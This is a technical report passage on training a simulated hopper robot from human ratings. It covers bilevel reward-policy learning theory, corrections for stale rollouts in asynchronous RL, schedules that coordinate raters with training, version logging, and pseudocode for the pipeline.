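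Language-model training often keeps the reward model fixed. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, which gives the policy a stationary objective while the critic keeps learning. But a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's outputs change, so *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and the reward model. *Cooper* (2025) trains both together and reports that the reward model's accuracy held steady throughout. It used mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong, so its result is only weak evidence that joint training would work for a network that learns from similarity ratings.

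The same conflict arises with the hopper. A slowly changing reward is easier for the policy to follow, but if the similarity network gives high scores to a bad landing, the policy needs a corrected reward quickly.

### What the theory of joint learning covers

Theorists usually treat reward and policy learning as a *bilevel* problem. The lower level finds the best policy π*(x) for a reward with parameters x, and the upper level chooses x to minimise a loss f(x, π*(x)), such as the error in predicting people's judgements. The loss depends on the policy because the policy determines which clips people see. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), Hong and colleagues proved in 2023 how fast a two-timescale method for such problems converges, and applied the result to actor–critic learning. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel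 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims the first bounds on the number of samples needed when the policy is parameterised, for example as a neural network.

In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) update the reward, the policy and the value estimates in one loop, changing the reward more slowly than the policy. They add an entropy bonus to the policy's objective, which makes the best policy unique and the problem easier to analyse. With a constant bonus, the number of samples needed to reduce the squared size of the gradient to ε grows as 1/ε³, so halving ε takes 8 times as many samples. If the bonus shrinks towards zero, so that the method solves the original problem without the bonus, the number grows as 1/ε¹⁰, and halving ε takes 1,024 times as many.

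The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, every state as a possible starting point, and enough randomness that every policy keeps visiting all states. But the hopper's 11 state variables and 3 torques are continuous, and its episodes presumably start from nearly the same pose.

In *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) study a setting closer to the hopper, with continuous states and neural-network policies, and their method needs only about 1/ε² samples. They also examine a common assumption in this field, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only when the policy is close to optimal. They construct a smooth policy that violates this condition even though the critic can represent every value exactly, so the policy can stop improving before it is optimal.

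Gaur and colleagues replace that assumption with a strong penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy, and they prove that learning stays in a region around the starting point. This is a serious limitation for the hopper, since a backflip is very far from the random behaviour it starts with. They also assume a finite set of actions and a critic built from fixed features, unlike an ordinary deep network. Finally, they assume that the program can ask for new feedback at every iteration, but the illustrative hopper run has only 150 ratings for 1,600 policy updates, or about 11 updates per rating. Slower learning rates don't solve this, because between ratings the similarity network can only fit the old judgements more closely.

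There is also a mismatch between the analysed algorithms and the pipeline. In the bilevel problem, the gradient of the loss has two parts:

$$\nabla\Phi=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\left(\frac{\partial \pi^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \pi}$$

Φ(x) is the loss after the policy has adapted to the reward, and the last term accounts for that adaptation. Gandhi's similarity network learns only from the ratings it already has, which corresponds to the first term. The convergence results therefore don't apply to it directly, even if every other assumption holds.

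Training can also converge without succeeding. Both papers guarantee convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is close to zero, but a joint solution with a low prediction error can still be useless. For example, if the similarity network always predicts 1, the policy keeps moving at random and the hopper never does a backflip. The rater therefore keeps giving nearly every clip a 1, so the network's predictions are almost always right.

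## Learning from behaviour that an older policy produced

Reinforcement learning can train on out-of-date data even when the similarity network doesn't change. Larger systems split the work between *actors*, which run the policy to produce rollouts, and a *learner*, which updates the policy. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic design. Each actor copies the learner's newest policy, runs it for a fixed number of steps and sends the results to a queue. The learner takes batches from the queue and keeps updating while the actors work. The system processed 250,000 video frames a second, more than 30 times as many as an earlier single-machine method, but it used far more hardware.

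Suppose the learner produces a new policy every second, and similarity network 3 scores every rollout. Three actors start with policy 20:

| Rollout | Policy that produced it | Newest policy when it finishes | Policy in training when the learner uses it | Policy lag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20 | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 23 | 23 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 21 | 24 | 4 |

B is old because its actor was slow, and C is old because it waited in the queue. The reward lag is zero for all three.

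### Reweighting the old actions

Let μ be the policy that produced a rollout and π the policy in training. The learner needs the average advantage of the actions that π would choose, but its data contain actions that μ chose. Multiplying and dividing by μ connects the two:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)A(s,a)=\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\rho\,A(s,a)\big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$$

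The fraction ρ is the *importance ratio*, the same weight that TRPO's surrogate objective puts on each advantage. The correction fails for actions that μ never tried, because there are no samples of them to reweight. Computing ρ requires each action's probability under the old policy, so IMPALA's actors send these probabilities with their rollouts.

As in TRPO, a single ratio corrects for the choice of action but not for the state. Correcting for a whole rollout requires multiplying the ratios of all its steps. At 30 steps a second, an 8-second hopper episode has 240 steps. The product is 116 if every ratio is 1.02 and 0.008 if every ratio is 0.98, so small differences at each step can give one rollout thousands of times the weight of another.

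Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, measure this problem with the *effective sample size*, here as a fraction of the N weighted samples:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size, as a fraction of N, equals 1 when all the weights w are the same and approaches 1/N when one sample has nearly all the weight. If one update moves the mean of one of the hopper's torques by 0.14σ, TRPO's limit in the earlier example, then for large N this fraction is e^−0.02, or 98%, with single-step ratios. With the product of 240 ratios, it is e^−4.8, or 0.8%, so a thousand rollouts provide about as much information as eight fresh ones.

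Single-step ratios are much more forgiving, but they also deteriorate as the lag grows. The result depends on whether successive updates move the torque in the same direction or in unrelated ones:

| Policy lag | Effective sample size, same direction | Effective sample size, unrelated directions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 92% | 96% |
| 4 | 73% | 92% |
| 8 | 28% | 85% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 73% |

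These figures follow from the normal distribution and leave out the mismatch in states, so the real loss may be larger.

### What a cap gains and costs

A common remedy is to *truncate* the ratio, replacing any value above a cap with the cap. Suppose the hopper can tuck, which gives a reward of 1, or stay straight, which gives 0.4. The old policy tucked 5% of the time and the new one would tuck 50% of the time, so the ratio for a tuck is 10. The new policy's true average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

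Without a cap, the weighted average is right in the long run, but a single sample has a standard deviation of 2.13 because rare tucks count ten times. A cap of 5 reduces the standard deviation to 1.04, but it also halves the contribution of tucks, so the estimate tends towards 0.45 instead of 0.7. With ten samples, the cap reduces the typical error from 0.67 to 0.41. With 100 samples, it increases the error from 0.21 to 0.27, because more data reduce the noise but not the bias.

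Espeholt and colleagues use two caps in their method, V-trace, which also corrects the critic. The first caps the ratio for the current step and determines which policy's value the critic learns. With a cap of 5 in the example above, the critic would learn the value of a policy that tucks a third of the time, which is between the old policy and the new one. The second caps the ratios that V-trace multiplies to carry later rewards back to earlier states. It affects how fast the critic learns but not the value it eventually reaches. If this cap is 1, the product can't exceed 1, but it still shrinks towards zero when many of the ratios are below 1, so distant rewards count for little.

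### Keeping the limit around the current policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) *clips* the ratio for a different purpose, which is to stop a single update from changing the policy too much. It maximises the average of:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage stops affecting the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops affecting it once its ratio falls below 0.8. This works well when μ is the policy from just before the update. If μ is much older, many ratios are outside this range before the update begins, and those actions affect the gradient only if they would move the policy back towards μ.

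Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, solve this by separating the policy that produced the data, π_behav, from a recent policy that limits the update, π_prox:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\big(uA,\ \text{clip}(u,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big),\qquad u=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Suppose a good action had a probability of 0.10 under the policy that produced the data, has 0.15 under the recent policy and would have 0.16 after the update. Ordinary PPO divides 0.16 by 0.10 and clips the resulting ratio of 1.6, so the action contributes nothing to the gradient. The decoupled version clips based on u, which is 0.16 divided by 0.15, or about 1.07. The action therefore still contributes, with a weight of 1.5 (0.15 divided by 0.10) to correct for the age of the data.

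Experiments on 16 video games tested this by holding data back for a fixed number of iterations, each covering 65,536 environment steps. With ordinary PPO, even a short delay reduced performance. The decoupled version lost little until the data were about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 steps. Keeping the new policy close to the one that produced the data made training more stable when the data were very old, but slowed learning when the delay was short.

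OpenAI had already run into this problem with its agent for the strategy game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), actors at first finished whole games before sending any data, so the data was hours and thousands of gradient steps old when it arrived, and the resulting updates were often useless or destructive. In smaller experiments, adding a lag of about eight policy versions slowed training significantly, so OpenAI aimed for a lag between zero and one in the final system. Each version was 32 gradient steps, so these lag counts aren't directly comparable with those from other systems.

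### The early measurements on language models

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, studied this question in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models. They first trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and a smaller one, trained on its choices, supplied the reward. The smaller model stayed fixed while the policy learned.

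The experiment created lag by generating N small batches with one policy and then making N updates, one per batch. The first update had no lag and the last had a lag of N − 1. N ranged from 1 to 64, so the lag reached 63 updates. PPO did best with N = 1 and almost as well with N = 2, then got steadily worse as N increased. Old data slowed the model's progress but didn't much change the quality of PPO's summaries at a given distance from the starting model.

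Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) was the algorithm most robust to old data. It generates two responses to a prompt, uses the reward model to pick the better one, and makes that response more likely relative to the other. It was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. Training only on the better of two responses was much less robust, so Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that the contrast between the two responses helps. A larger policy also made training more robust to lag, but a larger reward model did not.

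The asynchronous system used a lag of only one update. With it, a summarising model with 2.8 billion parameters reached the same final quality 25% faster than with synchronous training. But the synchronous version generated text with a slower software library, so asynchrony doesn't account for all of the speedup.

For the larger experiments, both versions used the fast library. The reported speed-ups mix two definitions, so the table gives both the ratio of speeds and the share of time saved:

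| Training run | Synchronous, minutes | Asynchronous, minutes | Speed ratio | Time saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8-billion-parameter chatbot, main text | 230 | 142 | 1.62 | 38% |
| Same chatbot, appendix | 213 | 154 | 1.38 | 28% |
| Same chatbot with PPO | 507 | 446 | 1.14 | 12% |
| 1-billion-parameter model, school mathematics | 218 | 129 | 1.69 | 41% |

The headline figure of about 40% for the chatbot matches both the time saved in the main text and the increase in speed in the appendix. The appendix seems more reliable because its times agree with the durations reported for individual steps. The headline 68% for mathematics is an increase in speed, which corresponds to 41% less time. Both chatbot runs with online DPO beat human-written responses 57.2% of the time. In mathematics, the asynchronous model solved 52.6% of the test problems and the synchronous one 52.2%.

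In the mathematics run, generating a batch took 12.2 seconds and training on it took 12.8. Done one after the other, with a little overhead, the two steps took 25.5 seconds. Overlapping them should have reduced this to about 12.9 seconds, but moving data and parameters between the processes raised it to 15.1. If each job has its own hardware and a fixed duration, overlapping can at most double the speed, and only when both take equally long.

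### Larger lags and how systems limit them

Later systems save more time because language models write responses of very different lengths, and a synchronous system has to wait for the longest one in each batch. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, let generation continue without this wait but limit how far it can run ahead. If i is the current policy version, B the batch size and η the maximum lag, the system starts rollout number N_r only if:

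$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_r-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+\eta$$

If the policy is at version 10, each batch holds 100 rollouts and the maximum lag is 2 versions, the system can start up to 1,300 rollouts in total. The last of these belong to the batch that will train version 12. The learner uses the oldest rollouts first so that none wait beyond the limit.

Fu and colleagues combined this limit with Hilton's decoupled objective and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. The synchronous model scored 42.0% on AIME24, a set of competition problems. With lag, the scores were:

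| Maximum lag | Ordinary PPO (%) | Decoupled objective (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The decoupled objective clearly helps, but unlimited lag still does harm. Each score comes from a single run with the same random seed, which may explain why ordinary PPO did worse with a limit of 4 than with 8. Fu and colleagues chose a limit of 8 for mathematics and 4 for programming. In their main comparison, asynchronous training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 14.8 hours instead of 41.0, with almost the same score.

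AReaL also interrupts unfinished responses to install a new policy, then resumes them. PipelineRL does the same after every update, so the beginning of a response may come from a much older policy than the end. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, capping the importance ratios at 5. Some of the earliest words in its responses came from a policy roughly 50 updates old, but the effective sample size was about the same as in conventional training with eight updates per round of generation.

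The conventional version became unstable at 32 updates per round and diverged at 64. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as the 32-update version, although Piché and colleagues partly estimated the conventional version's speed instead of measuring it on the full hardware. The comparison suggests that maximum lag is a poor guide when little of the data is that old.

Hardware placement also affects lag. In *KnitTrans* (2026), systems that generate and train on separate machines had an average lag about one step higher than systems that take turns on the same machines, under the same lag control. Correction may be unnecessary when the lag is small. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its learning algorithm unchanged and relies on scheduling and short queues, but makes no claim about larger lags.

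### Which old rollouts to drop

A system can also discard data that are too old. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a large training run that drops a response once too many policy versions have contributed to it. But according to *Laminar* (2025), a limit that works best early in training can later become inefficient or unstable.

Older responses can also be less accurate because their problems are harder, rather than because of their age. In *DORA* (2026), responses with no lag were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those with a lag of one. The older responses were also 47% longer at the median, since a long response is more likely to be unfinished when a new policy arrives. Among problems of similar difficulty, the accuracy gap shrank to less than 0.6 percentage points. Discarding old responses could therefore remove many attempts at hard problems. However, the comparison only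 measures correctness, so it doesn't establish that old responses are equally useful for training.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* proposes a more selective filter. It sets the number of responses to reject according to how full the waiting pool is. It applies the full penalty to the time a response spends waiting, but a smaller one to the time spent generating it if the policy has changed little on the part already written. The filter did better than training on every response and kept most of the time saved by asynchrony.

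*Stale but Stable* (2026) keeps old data but gives it less influence. A single clipping range is either too tight for most words or too loose for the few that fit the current policy badly. The method therefore tightens the range only for words whose old and new probabilities are unusually far apart, and only for changes that would move them further apart.

### Old data also mislead the critic

Reweighting actions doesn't correct their estimated advantages. In the hopper, an old rollout may show a good take-off followed by a crash, although the current policy would land safely. The take-off's estimated advantage is then too low for the current policy.

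*COPC* (2026) corrects both parts of the update because the best correction for one depends on the other. It reports that its gains persist at a lag of 64 steps and that training runs 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

The critic is harder to correct in language models, where the reward often comes only at the end of the response. A short correction may not reach the reward, and a long one multiplies so many ratios that their product becomes useless. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses ratios only for the first part of the remaining response and adds up the later rewards without correction. Its training remained stable with data 50 updates old and ran 2.46 times as fast per step as synchronous training.

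This problem is easier for the hopper because the similarity network gives a reward at every step. Even a correction over ten steps includes ten rewards, so the critic can learn something without multiplying 240 ratios.

### What applies to the imitation pipeline

The language-model experiments usually score responses with a fixed reward model or an automatic checker, and no one rates responses during training. They therefore measure the effect of policy lag, but not of old ratings or a changing reward. In a hopper pipeline with separate actors, a rollout can come from an old policy and also carry an old reward, so it would need an importance ratio and a new score.

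The lag limits don't transfer directly either. A language model usually starts reinforcement learning with most of its skills in place and changes slightly at each update. The hopper starts with random movements and has to learn a backflip, so its policy may change much more over eight updates. Hilton's games are a closer match, but each iteration there covered 65,536 steps, while eight updates in the illustrative hopper run cover only 40,000. The effective sample size is a better guide than the number of updates or steps, and the learner can compute it for every batch.

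To use older rollouts, TRPO would only need to compute the importance ratio relative to the policy that produced the data, while keeping the trust region around the current policy. Nobody seems to have tested this version of TRPO with a similarity network.

A cautious design would collect the next batch while the learner trains on the last one, giving a lag of one. At 2,000 steps a second, collecting 5,000 steps takes 2.5 seconds. If an update takes 1 second, overlapping the two reduces each cycle from 3.5 to 2.5 seconds, and an 8-million-step run from 93 minutes to 67. By the estimate above, using the older data would reduce the effective sample size by about 2%. The time saved seems worth that loss, though the estimate ignores the change in states.

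There is less reason to accept a larger lag. If every episode runs for the full 8 seconds of the video, there are no unusually long rollouts to wait for. Each episode takes only 0.12 seconds to simulate at this speed, so changing the policy halfway through would gain little.

Faster training also leaves the rater less time. At the Atari rate, the 150 ratings collected during the run take about 12 minutes. With enough actors to simulate 16,000 steps a second and a learner that could keep up, the run would end after 8.3 minutes, before the rater had finished. Clips can also be old before anyone sees them. If the feedback process takes them from rollouts with a lag of four, they are about 20,000 steps old when they join the rating queue. Taking clips straight from the actors avoids the part of this delay spent waiting for the learner.

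## Coordinating the processes: schedules, queues and version records

The age of the clips, ratings and rewards depends on which process waits for which. Ibarz and colleagues alternated between training the policy and training the reward model, while Christiano and colleagues let all three processes run without waiting. A builder can also let every process run freely until a delay passes a limit, then hold back whichever is too far ahead.

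### Taking turns

In Ibarz's protocol, the reward model first trains for 50,000 batches on the initial set of comparisons. The run then has 500 rounds. In each round, the agent takes 100,000 steps with the reward model fixed, followed by labelling and 6,250 batches of reward-model training.

The processes took turns less strictly with human annotators, who labelled clips only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. The reward model still trained after every round, so about 11 of every 12 training periods had no new human labels. At this pace a full run takes about 250 hours, or just over ten days, and includes about 42 labelling sessions.

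If the labels followed Ibarz's full schedule exactly, the first session would have had about 565 comparisons and taken 45 minutes, while the last would have had fewer than 60 and taken under five minutes.

Taking turns makes debugging easier. The reward changes only at known moments, so if the policy suddenly gets worse in the middle of a round, a new reward model can't be the cause. The order of events is also the same every time, so a builder with saved ratings and random seeds can repeat a run almost exactly.

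Stopping the simulator for every rating adds little time for the hopper. An 8-million-step run takes 67 minutes at the assumed 2,000 steps a second, and 150 ratings add 12 minutes, for a total of 79. A builder with one rater at the keyboard should probably start with this arrangement, because saving 12 minutes hardly justifies running three processes that can fail in different ways.

### Running freely

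In Christiano's arrangement, the policy keeps using the last reward model until a new one is ready, and the reward model keeps training on old labels until new ones arrive. Only the human contractors had to follow a schedule. They signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and were told they could start up to 10 minutes early or late for the simulated robots and up to 30 minutes for Atari.

The same tolerance would be risky for a fast simulator. The hopper covers 1.2 million steps in ten minutes, which is 15% of the illustrative run. A rater who was ten minutes late would miss much of the period when the policy first learns to jump.

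Running freely works well when the policy changes slowly compared with raters' working hours, as on a physical robot, or when enough raters work in shifts that someone is always available. It works poorly with a fast simulator and a single rater.

### Running freely up to a limit

Fu's AReaL limits how many rollouts the system can start before training catches up. A hopper pipeline needs a similar limit on how much the policy can train while ratings are overdue. No process waits while the rater keeps up, but if the rater leaves, training slows and then stops.

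The table compares the three arrangements for the 8 million steps and 150 ratings that follow the opening stage. The last row uses limits explained below.

| Arrangement | Duration with the rater present | Steps without new ratings if the rater leaves for an hour | Best use |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Taking turns | 79 minutes | Up to one round | Short simulated runs and debugging |
| Running freely | 67 minutes | Up to 7.2 million | Slow robots, or raters in continuous shifts |
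| Running freely up to a limit | 67 minutes | About 660,000 | Long runs with raters who come and go |

The limit requires extra code, and someone has to choose its thresholds. It is worth the trouble for a run of several days, because without it, either the machine sits idle every night or the policy trains until morning on the previous day's ratings.

### What to record

Without version records, a builder can't tell whether a bad policy learned from old ratings, an old reward or neither. The table shows a recommended record for one clip, with invented values.

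| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Run and clip number | Run 1, clip 211 | Identifies the clip even after a restart |
| Policy version | 155 | Identifies the policy that made it |
| Step when made | 775,000 | Starts the count for the rating age |
| Demonstration frames | 96–104 | Pairs the clip with the right part of the video |
| Time and step when shown | 10:23:10, step 779,000 | Gives the wait before a person saw it |
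| Time and step when rated | 10:23:15, step 789,000 | Gives the time the person took |
| Rater and rating | Rater A, 3 | Allows checks for drift |
| Step and network version at first use | Step 871,000, network 3 | Completes the rating age |

The rating age here is 871,000 − 775,000 = 96,000 steps. Of these, 4,000 passed before the rater saw the clip, 10,000 while the rater judged it, and 82,000 between the judgment and its use in training. A faster rater could remove at most 10,000 steps, so using the rating sooner could reduce the age much more.

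The record needs both clock times and step counts. Seconds measure how people work, and steps measure how much the policy has trained.

Each reward also needs a record of which version of the similarity network produced it. If one version scores a whole batch of 5,000 steps, one version number per batch is enough, which comes to 1,600 for the run. A replay buffer needs a version number for every transition, because its samples mix steps from many batches. The normalisation constants should have the same version number as the network, since the reward depends on both.

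Storing the state and action numbers for all 350 clips takes less than 200 kilobytes, since each nine-frame clip has 9 × 14 = 126 of them, or about 500 bytes. The builder should also save either the rendered video or the simulator's complete state, because the hopper's usual 11 state numbers leave out its horizontal position and so aren't enough to recreate exactly what the rater saw.

Camera images from real robots need more careful memory management. *SOP* (2026) describes a system that trains a shared policy on data from a fleet of robots. The system keeps only small records in memory, such as episode identifiers and frame counts, and loads images when they are selected for training. This reduces memory use by a factor of more than 100 compared with loading everything.

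### Why ratings should come in groups

A new version of the similarity network can be considered after every ten ratings, as suggested earlier. If the program spreads those ten ratings evenly over the run, the first isn't used in training until nine more arrive. Early in the run, when a rating is due about every 37,000 steps, that wait is more than 330,000 steps.

Asking for all ten ratings together is better. They take about 48 seconds, or 96,000 steps, so even the first is fairly recent when training begins. The rater also gets a few minutes off between sessions, instead of sitting at the screen for one clip every 20 or 30 seconds.

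For 15 sessions with the gentler decay recommended earlier, session k falls due at step:

$$T_k=8{,}000{,}000\left(2^{k/15}-1\right)$$

The first session is due at step 378,000 and the second at 775,000. The gaps between sessions grow slowly, and the last one is 723,000 steps, or six minutes.

### The three processes in pseudocode

The procedure below assumes one rater, the 8-second video and 5,000 steps per policy update. A session is *due* when the step count reaches T_k. The similarity-network process closes the session after using its ratings.

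```text
REINFORCEMENT LEARNING
Reads:  newest similarity network, session status
Writes: candidate clips, step count, checkpoints

wait until network 1 exists
repeat until the run ends:
    overdue = steps since the open session fell due
              (0 if no session is open)
    if overdue >= 300,000:
        wait until the session closes
    else if overdue >= 150,000:
        run the next batch at quarter speed
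    else:
        run the next batch at full speed

    collect about 5,000 steps, in whole episodes
    load the newest similarity network
    score the whole batch with it and record its version
    cut one clip for each 0.3-second part of the video
    replace all candidate clips with these new clips
    update the critic, then the policy
    add 1 to the policy version and publish the step count

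FEEDBACK
Reads:  candidate clips, step count, session status
Writes: rating log

for the first 200 ratings, use clips of random actions
then repeat:
    if no session is due:
        show the expected time of the next one and wait
    if the session already has ten ratings:
        wait until it closes
    if there are no candidate clips:
        tell the rater and try again in one second

    choose the part of the video with the fewest ratings
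    copy its clip, show it and record the time and step
    wait up to 60 seconds for a rating or "can't tell"
    if there is no answer:
        remove the clip and show a "ready" button
    else:
        write the answer to disk before showing another clip

SIMILARITY-NETWORK TRAINING
Reads:  rating log, newest similarity network
Writes: new network versions, session status

wait for 200 ratings, then train and publish network 1
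repeat:
    wait until the open session has ten ratings
    train a copy of the newest network on all ratings
    check the copy on held-out ratings and stored clips
    if it passes:
        publish it as the next version
    else:
        keep the old network and alert the builder
    record which ratings were used and close the session
```

The early reward-model training, the message when clips run out and the "can't tell" answer come from Christiano and colleagues. The 200 opening ratings of random actions come from Gandhi and colleagues.

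The groups of ten, the step limits and the 60-second timeout are recommendations that no experiment has tested. Pausing reward-model training when no new labels come in is also a deliberate change from Christiano's and Ibarz's systems, which kept training. With only 350 ratings, continued training would mostly increase overfitting.

The limits allow for an ordinary session. The policy takes about 96,000 steps while the rater gives ten ratings, which leaves another 27 seconds for training and checks before the policy slows down. Slowing down helps when the rater is present but taking longer than usual, because at quarter speed the policy trains for 2,400 steps during an average rating instead of 9,600. If the rater has left, slowing down only delays the stop. A builder who wants simpler code can leave out the slowdown.

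A session can also stop partway, for example after six of its ten ratings. The trainer could use those six while the policy waits, but the session should stay open until the other four arrive. Otherwise a rater who keeps leaving early would gradually fall behind schedule without ever triggering the limit.

### Queue limits and old clips

In this procedure, each new batch replaces all the waiting clips, so there are never more than 27 waiting, one for each part of the video. Only the clip on the rater's screen can become much older than these, and the program removes it after a minute.

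Matthew Rahtz's reproduction of Christiano's system uses a small queue for clips. HumanCompatibleAI's *learning-from-human-preferences* (2020), which builds on his code, describes how it works. If the queue is full, the program drops new clips so that the agent never has to wait for the rater. The rating interface, however, waits until it can hand over each choice, and a background thread keeps receiving choices while the reward model trains.

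It makes sense to treat clips as disposable and human judgements as valuable, but when the queue is full, a hopper pipeline should discard the oldest clips rather than the new ones. Otherwise, if a rater leaves for an hour, the queue will still hold clips from the start of the break when they return. The interface also keeps its own collection of clips and chooses from it, so a short queue doesn't guarantee recent clips.

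With several raters, the pipeline needs a queue that reserves each clip for one rater, so that two people don't rate the same clip by accident. The reservation should expire if the rater doesn't answer. The queue should hold no more clips than the raters can judge within the chosen age limit. For example, two raters judge 25 clips a minute at the Atari rate. If clips should be at most 60,000 steps old when rated, which is 30 seconds at full speed, the limit is 12 clips, including the ones on screen.

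A clip that expires before anyone sees it can go, but a rated clip should stay in the training data, however old it is.

### Publishing a network in one piece

The policy must never load a partly written network. The trainer should write the complete file under a temporary name, check it, and then rename it to its final version number. It should update the small file that contains the newest version number only after the rename, so that any process reading this file gets either the old version or the new one.

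The file should include the weights, the normalisation constants and the number of ratings used. Suppose network 4 has an average prediction of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while network 5 has an average of 2.6. If the policy combines network 5's weights with network 4's constants, rewards rise by (2.6 − 1.9)/0.5 = 1.4 on average. This mismatch doesn't crash the program, but it makes the critic learn a change in reward that no rating caused.

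The procedure loads a new network only between batches, and larger systems also change models at boundaries. In *SOP*, the learner publishes new weights every 25 training steps, and robots pick them up between episodes, so a policy change doesn't corrupt a recorded episode. Each update is about 780 megabytes and takes seconds to tens of seconds to reach the robots.

SOP also writes episodes atomically, storing either the whole episode or none of it. A message queue then notifies the learner and retries if delivery fails. Retries can deliver the same message twice, so a hopper pipeline that uses them should ignore any clip number already in its rating log to avoid counting one rating twice.

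### Restarting after a crash

A policy checkpoint should contain the policy, the critic, their optimiser states, the random-number state and the step count. It should also record which similarity network is newest and which entry in the rating log is last. If the checkpoint contains only the policy's weights, training can resume, but the critic has to be trained from scratch and the session schedule may restart from zero.

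Suppose the last checkpoint is from step 3.0 million, at policy version 600, and the machine crashes at step 3.2 million, at version 640. After the restart, the program creates versions 601 to 640 again, but random variation makes them different policies. The log may then contain two clips from "version 620" that came from different networks. Labeling each clip with a run number that increases at every restart distinguishes them.

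Ratings from the lost 200,000 steps remain useful because a person judged real behaviour, so the similarity network may be newer than the policy checkpoint. The policy can load this newer network, but it should first collect one batch to train the critic on the new rewards.

It is reasonable to save the policy every few minutes but each rating immediately. Rerunning 200,000 lost steps takes 100 seconds of computing, while replacing ten lost ratings takes 48 seconds of work from a person who may no longer be available.

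### One run with an hour-long absence

The timeline below applies these rules to one run. It assumes 4.8 seconds per rating, and ignores the time needed to train the networks.

| Minute | Environment step | Ratings | Newest network | Event |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None | The rater starts on clips of random actions |
| 16 | 0 | 200 | 1 | Reinforcement learning starts |
| 30 | 1.72 million | 240 | 5 | The fourth session ends and the rater leaves |
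| 33 | 2.08 million | 240 | 5 | The fifth session falls due |
| 35 | 2.23 million | 240 | 5 | The policy slows to quarter speed |
| 40 | 2.38 million | 240 | 5 | The policy stops |
| 90 | 2.38 million | 240 | 5 | The rater returns |
| 91 | 2.38 million | 250 | 6 | Training resumes with a new network |
| 138 | 8.00 million | 340 | 15 | The last session falls due |
| 139 | 8.10 million | 350 | 16 | The last rating arrives |
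| 143 | 8.60 million | 350 | 16 | The run ends |

After the rater leaves, the policy trains for three minutes within the rules, because no ratings are due yet. It then continues for another 300,000 steps, first at full speed and then slowly. By the time it stops, it has made about 130 updates since the rater left. This is a long stretch, but shorter than the 723,000-step gap before the final session.

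Without a limit, the policy would have completed the remaining 6.28 million steps in 52 minutes. The run would have finished before the rater came back, with only 40 of the 150 later ratings. More than three-quarters of the training would have used network 5, however inaccurately it scored the new behaviour.

When the rater returns, the ten waiting judgements are about the policy's latest behaviour, because the policy hasn't changed during the pause. The program shouldn't resume after the first rating, because the policy would keep maximising the same reward as before the pause until the trainer publishes network 6.

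Training has to continue for some time after the last session. If the run ended as soon as the 350th rating arrived, the final ten ratings would improve the similarity network but not the policy. The extra 500,000 steps allow 100 more updates.

A builder might want to use the hour when the computer would otherwise be idle. The program could run the stopped policy without updating it to collect a wider choice of clips for the next session. It could also save a copy of the policy and let the copy continue training. If the rater later finds that the copy has learned something bad, the builder can discard it and lose only computing time.

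### Software that already exists

OpenAI published its own implementation, rl-teacher, with three parts: a reward predictor that works with different agents, an example agent, and a web application for human feedback. Without the agents, it is less than 1,000 lines of Python. OpenAI recommends running the web application on a separate machine, which lets people give feedback without access to the computer that trains the policy.

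An example command in OpenAI's announcement collects 175 labels before training starts. That is a quarter of the 700 comparisons in Christiano et al.'s main robot experiments, and it matches their rule of drawing a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy.

The HumanCompatibleAI code comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Cody Wild reorganised Rahtz's reproduction in 2020. She put the system into a wrapper around the environment, which starts one subprocess to collect preferences and another to train the reward model. The wrapper then returns the predicted reward as if the environment had produced it, so an ordinary reinforcement learning program needs no changes to use the system.

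According to HumanCompatibleAI's documentation, the wrapper returns the environment's own reward until the reward model has trained for a set number of steps, ten in its example, and then switches to the predicted reward. The standard hopper's own reward favours moving forwards, so the policy could start learning to hop before it receives any reward for a backflip. A builder should delay policy training until after the switch.

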